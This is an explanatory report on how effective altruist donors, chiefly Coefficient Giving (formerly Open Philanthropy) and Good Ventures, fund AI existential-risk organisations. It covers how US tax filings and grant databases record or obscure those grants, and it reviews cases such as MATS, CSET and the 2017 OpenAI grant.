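# Effective Altruist Funding of AI Existential-Risk Organisations: Grant Totals, Recipients and Gaps in Disclosure

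## The kinds of money involved and the records that show it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of giving and working that do the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers at Oxford and charity analysts in the United States. Its early supporters gave mostly to global health and poverty relief, but many later came to think that reducing the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe could do more good. The movement has no membership list, and only some of the donors who fund its favoured causes call themselves effective altruists, so any figure for "EA money" depends on a judgement about whom to count.

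AI existential risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The usual argument is that companies may build systems more capable than people before anyone knows how to make those systems reliably do what people want. Critics reply that the scenario is speculative, or that it draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. For many years governments and universities funded little work on the problem, which left a few private donors to fund much of it. AI companies also run their own safety teams, but totals for philanthropic funding exclude those budgets.

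The largest private donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They are advised by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and their private foundation, Good Ventures, pays many of the grants it recommends. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, supplies most of the money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grant recommendations. Two other donors made their fortunes in cryptocurrency. Vitalik Buterin co-created the Ethereum network, and Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, financed the FTX Future Fund until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. Shareholders in AI companies are a newer source of money.

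### Four kinds of work under one total

A published total for "AI safety funding" usually combines money for four activities. Technical research examines what an AI model computes internally, whether it has dangerous abilities, and how to keep it under control when it misbehaves. Training and field-building helps people enter the field through courses, fellowships, student groups and shared offices. Policy work covers think tanks, advice to officials and the drafting of rules. Public advocacy addresses voters and readers through campaigns, advertising and press work.

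Because the totals combine money for research and advocacy, critics may present a total as a lobbying budget, while supporters may present the same figure as a science budget. Tax returns rarely settle the dispute. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) asks US charities to describe a grant's purpose more specifically than "charitable" or "educational", but it lists "general support" as an example of a description that is specific enough. An organisation with a research team, a fellowship and a Washington office can therefore receive $5 million for general support, and outsiders cannot tell how much went to each. Published breakdowns rely on the funder's own labels or on someone's interpretation of the recipient's website.

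### One grant in three sets of books

An adviser recommends a grant, a funder commits to it (often for several years), and the funder then pays it. Each stage has its own record, and the amounts and years may differ between records.

In an invented example, an adviser recommends in June 2024 that the Alder Foundation, a private foundation, give $3 million to the Birch Institute, a charity. Alder's board approves the grant in October and signs an unconditional agreement to pay $1 million each December from 2024 to 2026. The adviser lists the grant in its online database as $3 million, dated October 2024.

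Alder's tax return looks different. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF*, a foundation lists the grants it paid during the year on line 3a, and the grants it approved that year but had not paid by year-end on line 3b. Line 3b excludes grants approved in earlier years, even if they are still unpaid. Alder therefore enters $1 million on line 3a and $2 million on line 3b for 2024. In each of 2025 and 2026, it enters $1 million on line 3a and nothing on line 3b.

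Birch's accounts differ again. Most sizeable charities keep accrual books, which record income when somebody promises it. *Conditional Versus Unconditional Multi-Year Grants* (Sullivan, Reale and Koenecke, 2026) explains that a funder counts an unconditional promise in full in the year it makes it, generally marking later instalments down to their present value. The recipient records the promise as income in the same way. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, Birch books $1,000,000 + $1,000,000/1.05 + $1,000,000/1.05², or about $2.86 million, as income for 2024, and then adds the small remainder as the discount unwinds. If Birch keeps cash books, it records each million when it arrives. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* gives much the same guidance on how a charity should count a three-year pledge when calculating its public support.

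| Record | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's database | $3,000,000 | – | – | $3,000,000 |
| Alder's return, paid (line 3a) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Alder's return, approved but unpaid (line 3b) | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Birch's income, accrual books | $2,859,000 | $93,000 | $48,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Birch's income, cash books | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |

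Every entry is correct, but the entries are easy to misread. Adding up both lines of Alder's returns over the three years gives $5 million for a $3 million grant. Someone who reads only Birch's accrual accounts sees this source of income fall by 97 per cent in 2025, although Birch received the same amount of cash that year as the year before.

Conditions also affect when a grant is recorded. Suppose Alder must pay the later instalments only if Birch hires ten researchers. That money then generally enters neither side's accounts until Birch has substantially met the target. A payment schedule or a duty to send reports does not by itself make a grant conditional; according to Sullivan and colleagues, there must be both a measurable barrier and a right to withhold the money or take it back. The adviser's database may well list $3 million for both conditional and unconditional grants, in which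 case an outsider cannot tell from it how firm the promise is. The IRS also has foundations record unpaid commitments as "grants payable" whether or not they have told the recipients, so a foundation's balance sheet can include grants the recipients do not yet know about.

The amount reported also depends on the funder's legal form. Alder, a private foundation, reports $1 million as paid for 2024. If it were a public charity with accrual books, it would report about $2.86 million. Adding different funders' figures for the same year can therefore mix promises with payments.

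### Double counting

Double counting means adding the same money more than once. The most common cause in this field is regranting, where an organisation passes money it has received on to others. If Alder gives Birch $3 million and Birch gives $600,000 of it to a university laboratory, their two grant lists add up to $3.6 million, though Alder paid out only $3 million. A longer chain of regrants inflates the total further. Double counting also happens without regranting when a compiler counts a grant once from the adviser's database and again from the tax return of the foundation that paid it.

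Counting money at a single point avoids counting it twice. A total taken as money leaves the original donors shows how much they gave. The total is lower if taken when the money reaches the groups that spend it, because intermediaries keep some for their own staff and hold some in reserve, but this lower figure is the better guide to the money available to the field.

### What each legal vehicle lets the public see

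Which records exist depends on the giver's legal form, and one funder can use several. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, for example, lists payers that include a public charity, donor-advised funds, a social welfare organisation and a private foundation.

A **private foundation** is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the US tax category for charities, and its money usually comes from one family or company. Its records are the most complete of any kind of funder covered here. On Form 990-PF it lists every grant, including those made abroad, with the recipient's name and address and the grant's purpose and amount. It must also name anyone who gave it $5,000 or more in the year on Schedule B, an attachment to the form. Most exempt organisations may withhold these names from the public, but private foundations may not, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations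 returns and applications*.

These records are still incomplete. Foundations do not have to give recipients' tax numbers on Form 990-PF, so a reader must match grants by name, which is difficult when an organisation has changed its name or shares one with another. A group of nonprofits and researchers raised this problem with the IRS in the Aspen Institute's *Comments on U.S. Tax-Exempt Income Tax Return, Form 990 Series* (2025). Worse, they reported that Candid, which compiles nonprofit data, had found more than 2,000 cases among funders giving at least $500,000 a year, for fiscal years 2019 to 2024, in which the machine-readable return had no grant list or only part of one. Some returns listed a single "recipient" with a name like "See attachment". In many cases the PDF copy lacked the list too.

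A public charity is a 501(c)(3) organisation with broader support, and it files Form 990. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) require it to list the legal name, address and tax number of every US organisation that received more than $5,000 from it during the year, along with the amount and purpose. For grants to individuals, it gives only the type of help, the number of people and the total amount. Many grants in this field are stipends for single researchers, whose names therefore do not appear on the form.

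Public records show much less about a charity's donors. The charity reports its large contributors to the IRS on Schedule B, but the IRS withholds their names and addresses from the public. The amounts are public unless they would identify the contributor, according to the federal regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces. A reader may therefore learn that one unnamed donor gave $4 million. Searching other organisations' grant lists for the charity's name or tax number brings up foundations and public charities that gave to it, but not individuals who gave directly.

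Charities with annual receipts of $50,000 or less can send the IRS a short electronic notice that contains no funding data. According to Uchida (2026), in *Who funds your nonprofit?*, such charities make up nearly 60 per cent of US nonprofits. A new AI safety group may be in this category for its first year.

A **donor-advised fund** is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor, from which a donor recommends grants. The sponsor is legally the giver. It must file the full Form 990 and list its grants on Schedule I, which makes the recipients' names public. The donors' names stay private because Schedule D, where sponsors account for these funds, requires only totals across all accounts, and nothing on the return links a grant to a particular account. Public records therefore trace money from a known donor, or back from a recipient, only as far as the sponsor, unless one party publishes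 the link. Money can also stay in the account for years before the sponsor grants it.

A **501(c)(4) organisation** is a social welfare group that, unlike a charity, may lobby freely and do some election work. It files Form 990 and lists its US grants on Schedule I, as a public charity does, but its donors' names are not made public. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the IRS decided in 2018 to stop requiring donors' names from exempt groups other than 501(c)(3) organisations, saying it did not need them. The public could not see those names before the change either. Some funding can be found in the returns of private foundations, which must report any transfer to a non-charitable exempt organisation in a separate part of the return.

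**Limited liability company.** An LLC owned by a wealthy person is not a tax-exempt organisation. It files no Form 990 and publishes no grant list, and its owner can use it to make gifts, investments and political payments. If a charity is the sole owner, the charity normally reports the LLC's income and spending as its own, under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025).

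Many young projects have no charitable status and work under a **fiscal sponsor**, a registered charity that receives and administers money for them. The funder's tax return will then name the sponsor, and may or may not mention the project in the purpose column. The sponsor's return may not help either. The IRS does not treat money for part of the same legal entity as a grant, so a project inside the sponsor can spend millions without appearing on Schedule I.

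On April 23, 2026, the US Treasury announced that the IRS would revise Form 990 to make reporting on fiscal sponsorship and other matters clearer (*Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding*). Sternal and Klimon's *IRS Form 990 Is Changing; Here's Why Your Nonprofit Should Pay Attention* interprets this as a concern that sponsorship can obscure who controls a project's funds, though the Treasury also called such arrangements lawful and longstanding. EY's *Treasury announces pending Form 990 revisions amid push for greater transparency* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify any new questions for the form.

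A US public charity reports its foreign grants on Schedule F. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023), it gives the region, purpose and amount but leaves the columns for the recipient's identity blank. A grant to an institute in Oxford appears as a sum sent to "Europe (Including Iceland and Greenland)". Routing the money through an American intermediary does not reveal the recipient, because a grant to a US organisation for a designated foreign recipient also goes on Schedule F. Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, has compared a charity's domestic and foreign grant lists to show the contrast.

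According to Newsroom America's *IRS Updates Schedule F to Require Country-Level Reporting of Overseas Activities* (2026), charities will have to report the country of their overseas activities instead of the region from tax year 2026, unless they have specific reason to think that disclosure would endanger people or stop the work. This will make recipients much easier to narrow down in a field with several organisations in Britain, but the announced change is to the geographic detail, and the country alone does not identify a recipient. Private foundations are a better source because they name their foreign recipients, as are a recipient's own accounts if its home country publishes them.

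### How late the returns appear

Forms 990 and 990-PF are due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the organisation's financial year ends, which is May 15 for those that use the calendar year. The IRS grants an automatic six-month extension on request. Publication then takes up to two more years, according to Uchida. Alder's 2024 return could therefore be due as late as November 2025 and remain unpublished until late 2027, three years after the first payment and almost a year after the last.

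The Aspen Institute's letter describes almost three years of significant delays in posting tax returns between 2020 and 2023, when some returns became public months or even years after organisations filed them. The delays covered much of the period in which AI safety funding grew quickly, so a total compiled at the time could easily have missed grants that are on file today. ProPublica, the investigative newsroom, later added more than 900,000 recent filings to its free database, Nonprofit Explorer, once the IRS had released them.

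An exempt organisation must let the public inspect its returns and either supply copies on request or post them online. A reader who wants last year's Form 990 can therefore ask the charity for it without waiting for the IRS.

In the table, "standard" means the timetable above: four and a half months after the year ends, up to six more with an extension, and up to two years for publication.

| Vehicle | Main public record | Delay | Blind spot |
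|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Form 990-PF: grants one by one, and large donors by name | Standard | No tax numbers for recipients; some grant lists missing |
| Public charity | Form 990, with Schedule I for US grants over $5,000 | Standard | Donors' names; names of individual grantees |
| Donor-advised fund | The sponsor's Form 990 and Schedule I | Standard, after any wait in the account | Which donor recommended which grant |
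| 501(c)(4) organisation | Form 990 and Schedule I | Standard | Donors' names |
| LLC in private hands | None | No publication date | Everything the owner does not announce |
| Fiscal sponsor | The sponsor's Form 990 | Standard | Income and spending of each project |
| Foreign charity | Schedule F of a US charity that gives to it; accounts in its home country | Standard for Schedule F; home-country rules otherwise | Recipient's name on Schedule F |

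### Election and lobbying reports

Tax returns are a poor guide to political spending, some of which appears in two other sets of records. Political committees that report under federal election law do not have to file Form 990. They report to the Federal Election Commission during the campaign, far sooner than any tax return appears, and name their donors. These committees include super PACs, which may raise and spend without limit if they act independently of candidates. However, a super PAC's listed donor may be a 501(c)(4) organisation whose own donors are not named. Some other tax-exempt political organisations report to the IRS the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives $200 or more in a year.

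Lobbying reports, which registered lobbyists file with Congress every quarter, show roughly how much a client, such as an AI policy group, spent on lobbying and which subjects and bills it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each bill. A reader has to go back to the grant lists to find out who gave the group that money.

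## Coefficient Giving's yearly totals and the grants its database omits

Coefficient Giving directs more money to work on AI existential risk than any other funder, so misreading its figures distorts nearly every total for the field. It has published two figures for its AI funding in 2025, one more than twice the other, and an outside count of its public grant lists gives a third.

### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

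GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. Moskovitz and Tuna founded Good Ventures in 2011, according to the OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles*. They hired no staff for the foundation. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a philanthropy research centre, that they worked with GiveWell to create a separate project whose research other donors could also use. The project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and began funding AI safety in 2015. It became an independent organisation in 2017, according to InfluenceWatch, a reference site run by Capital Research Center.

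Open Philanthropy worked mainly for Good Ventures for most of its history, but other donors supplied a larger share of its funding by the time it renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024. In 2025 that amount passed $200 million, roughly a fifth of the total of over $1 billion it directed to all causes. Neither figure separates out AI funding.

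The old name had also stood for unusual openness. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director recalled that staff once published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, but that "radical transparency didn't scale well" as the organisation grew.

In November 2025, Coefficient Giving ended its single central grants database and turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join. Each fund now has its own page, which lists its grants and the donors who agree to be named. To get a total for AI, a reader has to decide which funds to add up.

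### Who pays the grants and who employs the staff

Four kinds of entity pay the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends: a private foundation (Good Ventures Foundation), a public charity (Coefficient Giving Advisors, Inc.), a 501(c)(4) organisation (the Coefficient Giving Action Fund) and donor-advised funds. Under its earlier name, the public charity housed funds that pool money from several donors. Coefficient Giving does not name the charities that sponsor the donor-advised funds.

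Most of the staff work for two other entities, neither of which makes grants. Coefficient Giving Research, a nonprofit, employs most of the people who study causes and evaluate past grants. Coefficient Giving LLC employs most of those who investigate and recommend grants and handle the transfers. A grantee may deal only with employees of the LLC but receive money that legally comes from Good Ventures. The research nonprofit's tax return does not list the AI grants.

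The main donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, sit on the boards of both employers, and Tuna chairs both. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, also sits on both boards, and Hassenfeld sits on the LLC's. Before the renaming, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* stated that Good Ventures had no employees and that Tuna and Moskovitz covered the adviser's operating costs.

Berger described the 2025 figure of over $200 million as money from donors other than Good Ventures, while Tuna described the same amount as money from donors "beyond Dustin and me". The name "Good Ventures" therefore seems to cover all of the couple's giving, including any that goes through a donor-advised fund and never appears in the foundation's accounts. Tax records also include an older, separate nonprofit called Good Ventures. ProPublica's *Good Ventures* page shows an October 2018 filing for this nonprofit, which is no longer on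 the IRS's list of exempt organisations. The foundation that pays AI grants has the tax number 46-1008520.

### The AI totals

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a post by the head of its grantmaking in those two areas, gives the longest series of yearly totals. The series covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives two figures for technical AI safety alone.

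| Figure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected; $352 million in August alone |
| Technical AI safety only | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Outside count of public entries in two funds | – | About $400 million | – |
| All causes, including global health and animal welfare | – | Over $1 billion | – |

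"Over $1 billion" appears twice in the table, once for the total the organisation directed across all causes in 2025 and once for the amount it expected to commit to AI alone in 2026.

The 2026 figure is a forecast. In his letter of March 12, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time creating new organisations that could absorb large sums later. But by August, Coefficient Giving was committing more in a month than in all of 2025.

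A few very large awards can produce a monthly total like August's. In the same post, Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, more than $70 million over two years for the research lab Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. It did not say it made these awards in August, but together they come to almost $300 million. Multiplying August's total by twelve would give $4.2 billion, about four times what the organisation expected for the year.

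None of the AI figures include biosecurity, which received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the part of 2026 that the post covers.

### Why the 2025 figures differ

The $157 million figure is smaller than the $351 million figure mostly because it covers only the technical AI safety team's grants. If the wider total includes all of those grants, as the wording suggests, the rest of it came to $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025. On that assumption, technical research grew from 27 per cent of the wider total in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2025.

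Mixing the two series gives badly misleading growth rates. Between 2024 and 2025, the technical figure rose 3.4-fold and the wider one 2.1-fold. Comparing the $46 million for 2024 in Berger's letter with the $351 million for 2025 in the later post would suggest that AI giving rose almost eightfold.

It is less clear whether the wider total includes AI policy grants. Its description mentions neither policy nor governance, so a literal reading would exclude them. But Berger's letter uses "AI safety and security" as a name for the whole field, including governance. Because the funder supports Washington think tanks, the difference could be tens of millions of dollars.

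The outside count came to about $400 million across 226 listed grants for 2025. Its compiler added the public entries of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. Before the renaming, a single programme paid for field-building across several risks, and Coefficient Giving then divided its work between these two funds. The opportunities fund now supports the effective altruism community, work that spans several risks, and some projects closer to AI. Counting the whole fund therefore includes money that is not for AI, but excluding it may omit some AI field-building.

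The public entries therefore add up to about $49 million more than the organisation's own total, even though the public lists omit some grants. Money for other causes raises the outside count, as do policy grants if the official total excludes them. Withheld and late entries lower it. The $49 million is the net result of these effects, not the size of any one of them. Adding the $65 million for biosecurity to the official AI total gives $416 million, which is close to the outside count only by coincidence, because biosecurity has its own fund.

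The grant counts are also hard to reconcile. Berger reported more than 200 grants in 2025 for technical AI safety alone. If the two funds list only 226 between them, at most about 25 remain for policy, training and everything else, which seems too few. Some entries combine several grants, which probably explains part of the discrepancy. It also means that dividing a total by the number of entries overstates the size of a typical grant.

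### Commitments and the foundation's payments

All three AI figures for 2025 appear to count what the funder awarded, including later years of multi-year grants, so the difference between commitments and payments explains little of the gaps among them. That difference matters when comparing any of the figures with a tax return.

Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 30, 2023 shows that the foundation recorded $369.4 million in promised grants for all causes in its books and paid out $320.9 million. An increase in grants owed but not yet paid, from $141.3 million to $188.2 million, accounts for nearly all of the difference.

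Readers could also mistake the foundation's income for its giving. Moskovitz contributed $1.91 billion to Good Ventures that year, almost all of it in publicly traded shares on June 15, 2023, but the foundation will give that money away over many years. Charitable disbursements, which ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page highlights, are a closer measure of giving, but they include running costs. They totalled $337.7 million that year, compared with $320.9 million in grants. The largest outside fee was $14.4 million, paid to Philanthropic Services Corp for grant administration.

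The return also does not divide grants by cause. It gives a short purpose for each grant, but some are too general to identify the cause. For example, the foundation made four payments totalling $26.7 million to the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and labelled all four "general support". Anyone calculating an AI total from the return has to decide how much of that money to include.

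No tax return can yet confirm the 2025 figures. The latest Good Ventures return in ProPublica's listing covers the year to June 2024, when the foundation disbursed $377.4 million across all causes. Calendar 2025 is split evenly between the foundation's fiscal years ending in June 2025 and June 2026. The return for the later year was due on November 15, 2026, or on May 15, 2027 with an extension. Good Ventures signed its 2022–23 return on the last day of the extended period. If it does so again, the return covering the second half of 2025 will not be available until well into 2027.

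### What the databases include, and how late

Each fund's database includes "the vast majority" of the grants the fund has made, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. Staff may also publish contracts that resemble grants, such as payments for public research. They typically add an entry within a few months of making the grant, and sometimes wait longer so that the recipient can announce it first, so any count of recent months will be low. A reader who added up the public entries for August 2026 that autumn could easily have found only part of the $352 million.

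Coefficient Giving leaves a grant out of its database, in what it calls rare cases, when publication could endanger the grantee's safety or privacy or make the work much less effective. It mentions sensitive political and legal environments in particular. In an earlier, more detailed version of the policy, Open Philanthropy explained that some grantees live in countries whose governments have a history of targeting people who run charitable projects, and that others ask for privacy. It also left out grants for work on contentious political issues, because publishing them could help opponents prepare to counter the grantees.

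That last reason matters a lot for AI because disclosing a grant for a legislative campaign, unlike one to a university laboratory, might help opponents prepare against the work. If staff apply the policy as written, the public lists will be least complete for policy and advocacy grants, which critics most want to see. The number of AI grants omitted for this reason is not public.

From 2012 to mid-2025 the organisation also published a separate page for most grants. Its communications team drafted a description, the employee who had investigated the grant approved it, and the recipient sometimes checked it for accuracy. For example, Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* covered a $55 million grant from January 2019. It named the investigator, gave the term as five years, described the think tank the money would launch, and noted that the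 think tank's staff had reviewed the text.

These details made the funding easier to trace. The term showed that an award covered several years, and some pages pointed to earlier grants to the same recipient or noted that the amount had changed. Coefficient Giving keeps the old summaries online, but under its policy it commits to publishing only a database entry for newer grants. It expected to commit nearly twice as much to AI in 2026 as in 2024 and 2025 combined, and none of those grants will have a page like the old ones.

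In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individuals who received grants and removed some names from older pages, though it still published the amount and focus area. The Good Ventures tax return for 2022–23 lists well over a hundred people who received scholarships, fellowships or prizes, with the amount for each, so it can contain more information about small grants to individual researchers than the funder's own website.

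### Checking an entry against the tax return

To confirm that Good Ventures paid a grant, a reader needs the recipient, amount and award date from the database. The award date determines which tax return to check. The foundation's fiscal year runs from July to June, and the IRS labels each return by the calendar year in which the fiscal year begins. A grant from December 2022 therefore belongs on the 2022 return, which ProPublica lists under the fiscal year ending June 2023.

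The next step is to find the recipient among the grants paid (line 3a) and the grants approved but not yet paid (line 3b), and add the two amounts. The search must use the legal recipient's name. Money for Epoch in 2022–23 appears under Rethink Priorities, a research charity, and money for the Lightcone project appears under the Center for Applied Rationality. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems pursue human interests, could also be confused with the ARC Research Institute, which is in the same list but has a different address and appears to be a biomedical institute.

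Four grants show the possible results. The two middle columns come from the 2022–23 return.

| Grant and award date | Amount on the funder's site | Paid | Approved, unpaid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, November 2022 | $1,250,000 | $1,250,000 | – | Full match |
| Center for a New American Security, July 2022 | $4,816,710, later $5,149,398 | $1,533,869 | $3,282,841 | Matches the first amount |
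| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, August 2021 | $38,920,000 | $17,890,000 | – | Partial; needs other years |
| FAR AI, December 2022 | $625,000 | – | – | No match |

The Alignment Research Center is the simplest case. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* describes a two-year grant, but the foundation paid all of it in the first financial year. A grant's term is therefore a poor guide to when the money is paid, and dividing this award evenly over two years would have put half of it in the wrong year. The website gives the grant's purpose as "general support", while the tax return gives it as research related to AI alignment.

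The return lists the grant to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on two lines, $1,533,869 and $3,282,841. They add up to $4,816,710, exactly the amount in Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* as first published. In April 2024 the funder raised the amount by $332,688. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* gives the new amount but keeps the award date of July 2022. The total of AI grants for 2022 is therefore higher when calculated today than it was in 2023, although the funder decided on the extra money much later. Someone who compared today's entry with the return without knowing about the revision might suspect an error.

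One return is not enough to check the grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists an award of $38.92 million over three years. The payment of $17.89 million in 2022–23 is probably part of that award, but some of it could belong to the five-year grant made in 2019. Line 3b does not help with grants approved in earlier years, so a reader would have to add up the payments to Georgetown for CSET in every return since 2019 and compare the sum with the total of all the awards. The size of the 2021 award is also uncertain, because an article on CSET's website gives $42 million for what appears to be the same grant.

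The last entry, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, has no counterpart on the return. FAR AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, is listed there only for a $49,500 prize project. A grant that Good Ventures had approved in December 2022 should be on one line or the other by the following June. The most likely explanation is that another entity paid the $625,000, though the foundation might have paid it through an intermediary under another name. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy writes that it "recommended" the grant but does not name the payer.

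### Grants that Good Ventures did not pay

A reader who can't find a grant in the foundation's return has to check the other payers. A domestic grant from Coefficient Giving Advisors or the Action Fund should be traceable through that entity's Schedule I, but a foreign grant will not be.

Grants made through donor-advised funds cannot be reliably traced to individual donors. Large sponsors make thousands of grants, and their tax returns do not show which account funded each one. Coefficient Giving does not publish which sponsors its donors use, so even an exact match of name and amount would be suggestive at best.

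In its 2022–23 return, Good Ventures reported giving no money to any donor-advised fund that it or its insiders advised. It also reported no cash transfers to non-charitable exempt organisations, which rules out cash from the foundation to the Action Fund, listed under its old name as an organisation under common control. Anything that the Action Fund, or a donor-advised fund used by Moskovitz or Tuna, spent in that period therefore came from earlier years or from other sources, perhaps including the couple directly.

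A rough calculation suggests that Moskovitz and Tuna may have given large amounts outside the foundation. Berger put giving to all causes at over $1 billion in 2025, after growth of more than 50 per cent, which implies something like $650 million in 2024. Subtracting just over $100 million from other donors leaves about $550 million from the couple. The foundation disbursed $377.4 million in the year to June 2024. The difference is not an estimate of what the donor-advised funds paid, because the periods overlap by only six months and the $550 million may include money promised for later years. But it is large enough that the foundation's return should not be treated as a record of all the couple's giving.

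### No figure for unpublished grants

Coefficient Giving has not published the number or value of the grants it withholds, for AI or any other cause. "The vast majority" refers to the number of grants, so it is little help in estimating their value. If ten out of 200 grants were private, the phrase would still be accurate, but those ten would total $5 million at $500,000 each and $100 million at $10 million each.

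Subtracting the public entries from the official total for 2025 gives a negative number because the two cover different work, so the difference can't be used to estimate the omitted grants. Such an estimate would be possible if Coefficient Giving published the sum of its public entries next to each annual total, using the same scope for both.

Until then, the best available method is to run the tax check in reverse, by taking each AI-related payment on Good Ventures' return, looking it up in the databases, and listing those with no entry. Combined entries, intermediaries and changed names would produce many false alarms, and each would need checking by hand. The remaining payments would give a minimum for one payer's unlisted grants in one year. They would not include any private grant made through a donor-advised fund, the obvious route for a donor who wants to keep a grant quiet.

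## Organisations that grew on Coefficient Giving's grants, and groups that lost them

A funder that supplies much of the money in a small field may have found people already doing promising work and paid them to do more of it, or it may have decided what work the field would do by creating organisations, proposing plans and withdrawing support. Dated grants allow a partial test of these two explanations, because some of them show what existed before the money arrived and who suggested the work.

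### MATS and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to the programme that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Berger's annual letter for Coefficient Giving describes it as a side project at that point. Some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative wanted a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now employs a few dozen people, runs several cohorts of around 100 scholars each year, and admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants.

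Berger uses MATS to argue that early bets compound. MATS is a strong example, but the funder chose it in hindsight, and Berger disclosed that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. MATS reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. It rejects more than nine in ten applicants and may be picking people who would have entered the field anyway, so that figure does not measure how many careers it changed.

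The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) started with a $55 million grant, which Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2019, rather than growing out of a student group or small office. Open Philanthropy said the grant was to launch the think tank under Jason Matheny, former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. In a later entry, Good Ventures wrote that the 2019 money "incubated" CSET. That grant and another in August 2021 total $93.9 million. CSET called Open Philanthropy its main funder and put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Its other supporters included the Hewlett Foundation and Georgetown itself.

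The funder also backed Matheny in his later post as president of the RAND Corporation, giving RAND $2.5 million in 2025 to spend at his discretion. So even at CSET, Open Philanthropy was partly choosing a person with an established career and letting him decide how to use the money.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI, a nonprofit founded in 2015. According to *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a broader proposal of $30 million in general support, paid at $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy received no equity.

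Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant page that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership with OpenAI rather than from what the money would buy. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

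Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017) wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI risk, rather than the cash. On that view, influence ran partly from the grantee to the funder.

People later disputed whether the $30 million grant sped up OpenAI's rise. In the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant thought it virtually certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. The participant argued that OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit arm, though the original donors might also have given more. An academic chapter on the field attributes the same argument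 to Moskovitz.

Another participant compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, at $1 million a draw, with a 1 per cent chance each time of a breakthrough. Under this model, the grant's effect depends on how much other money OpenAI had. If it had none, $30 million would buy 30 draws and a 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 per cent, chance of at least one breakthrough. If it could already spend $1 billion, it would have 1,000 draws and a near-certain breakthrough, and 30 more would add about a thousandth of a percentage point. OpenAI's first donors had offered "up to $1B", according to the thread, but nobody there established how much of that it could have spent. The grant's defender rejected the urn model altogether, having watched another AI lab, Vicarious, raise several funding rounds on smaller milestones and a good story.

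None of this establishes whether the board seat changed OpenAI's conduct. The defender said that Karnofsky had encouraged the leadership to spend time on safety and governance, and that a single director's effect is hard to establish. In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to review each year whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Those reviews, if they took place, would be better evidence than anything in the thread.

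### Larger grants and larger plans in 2026

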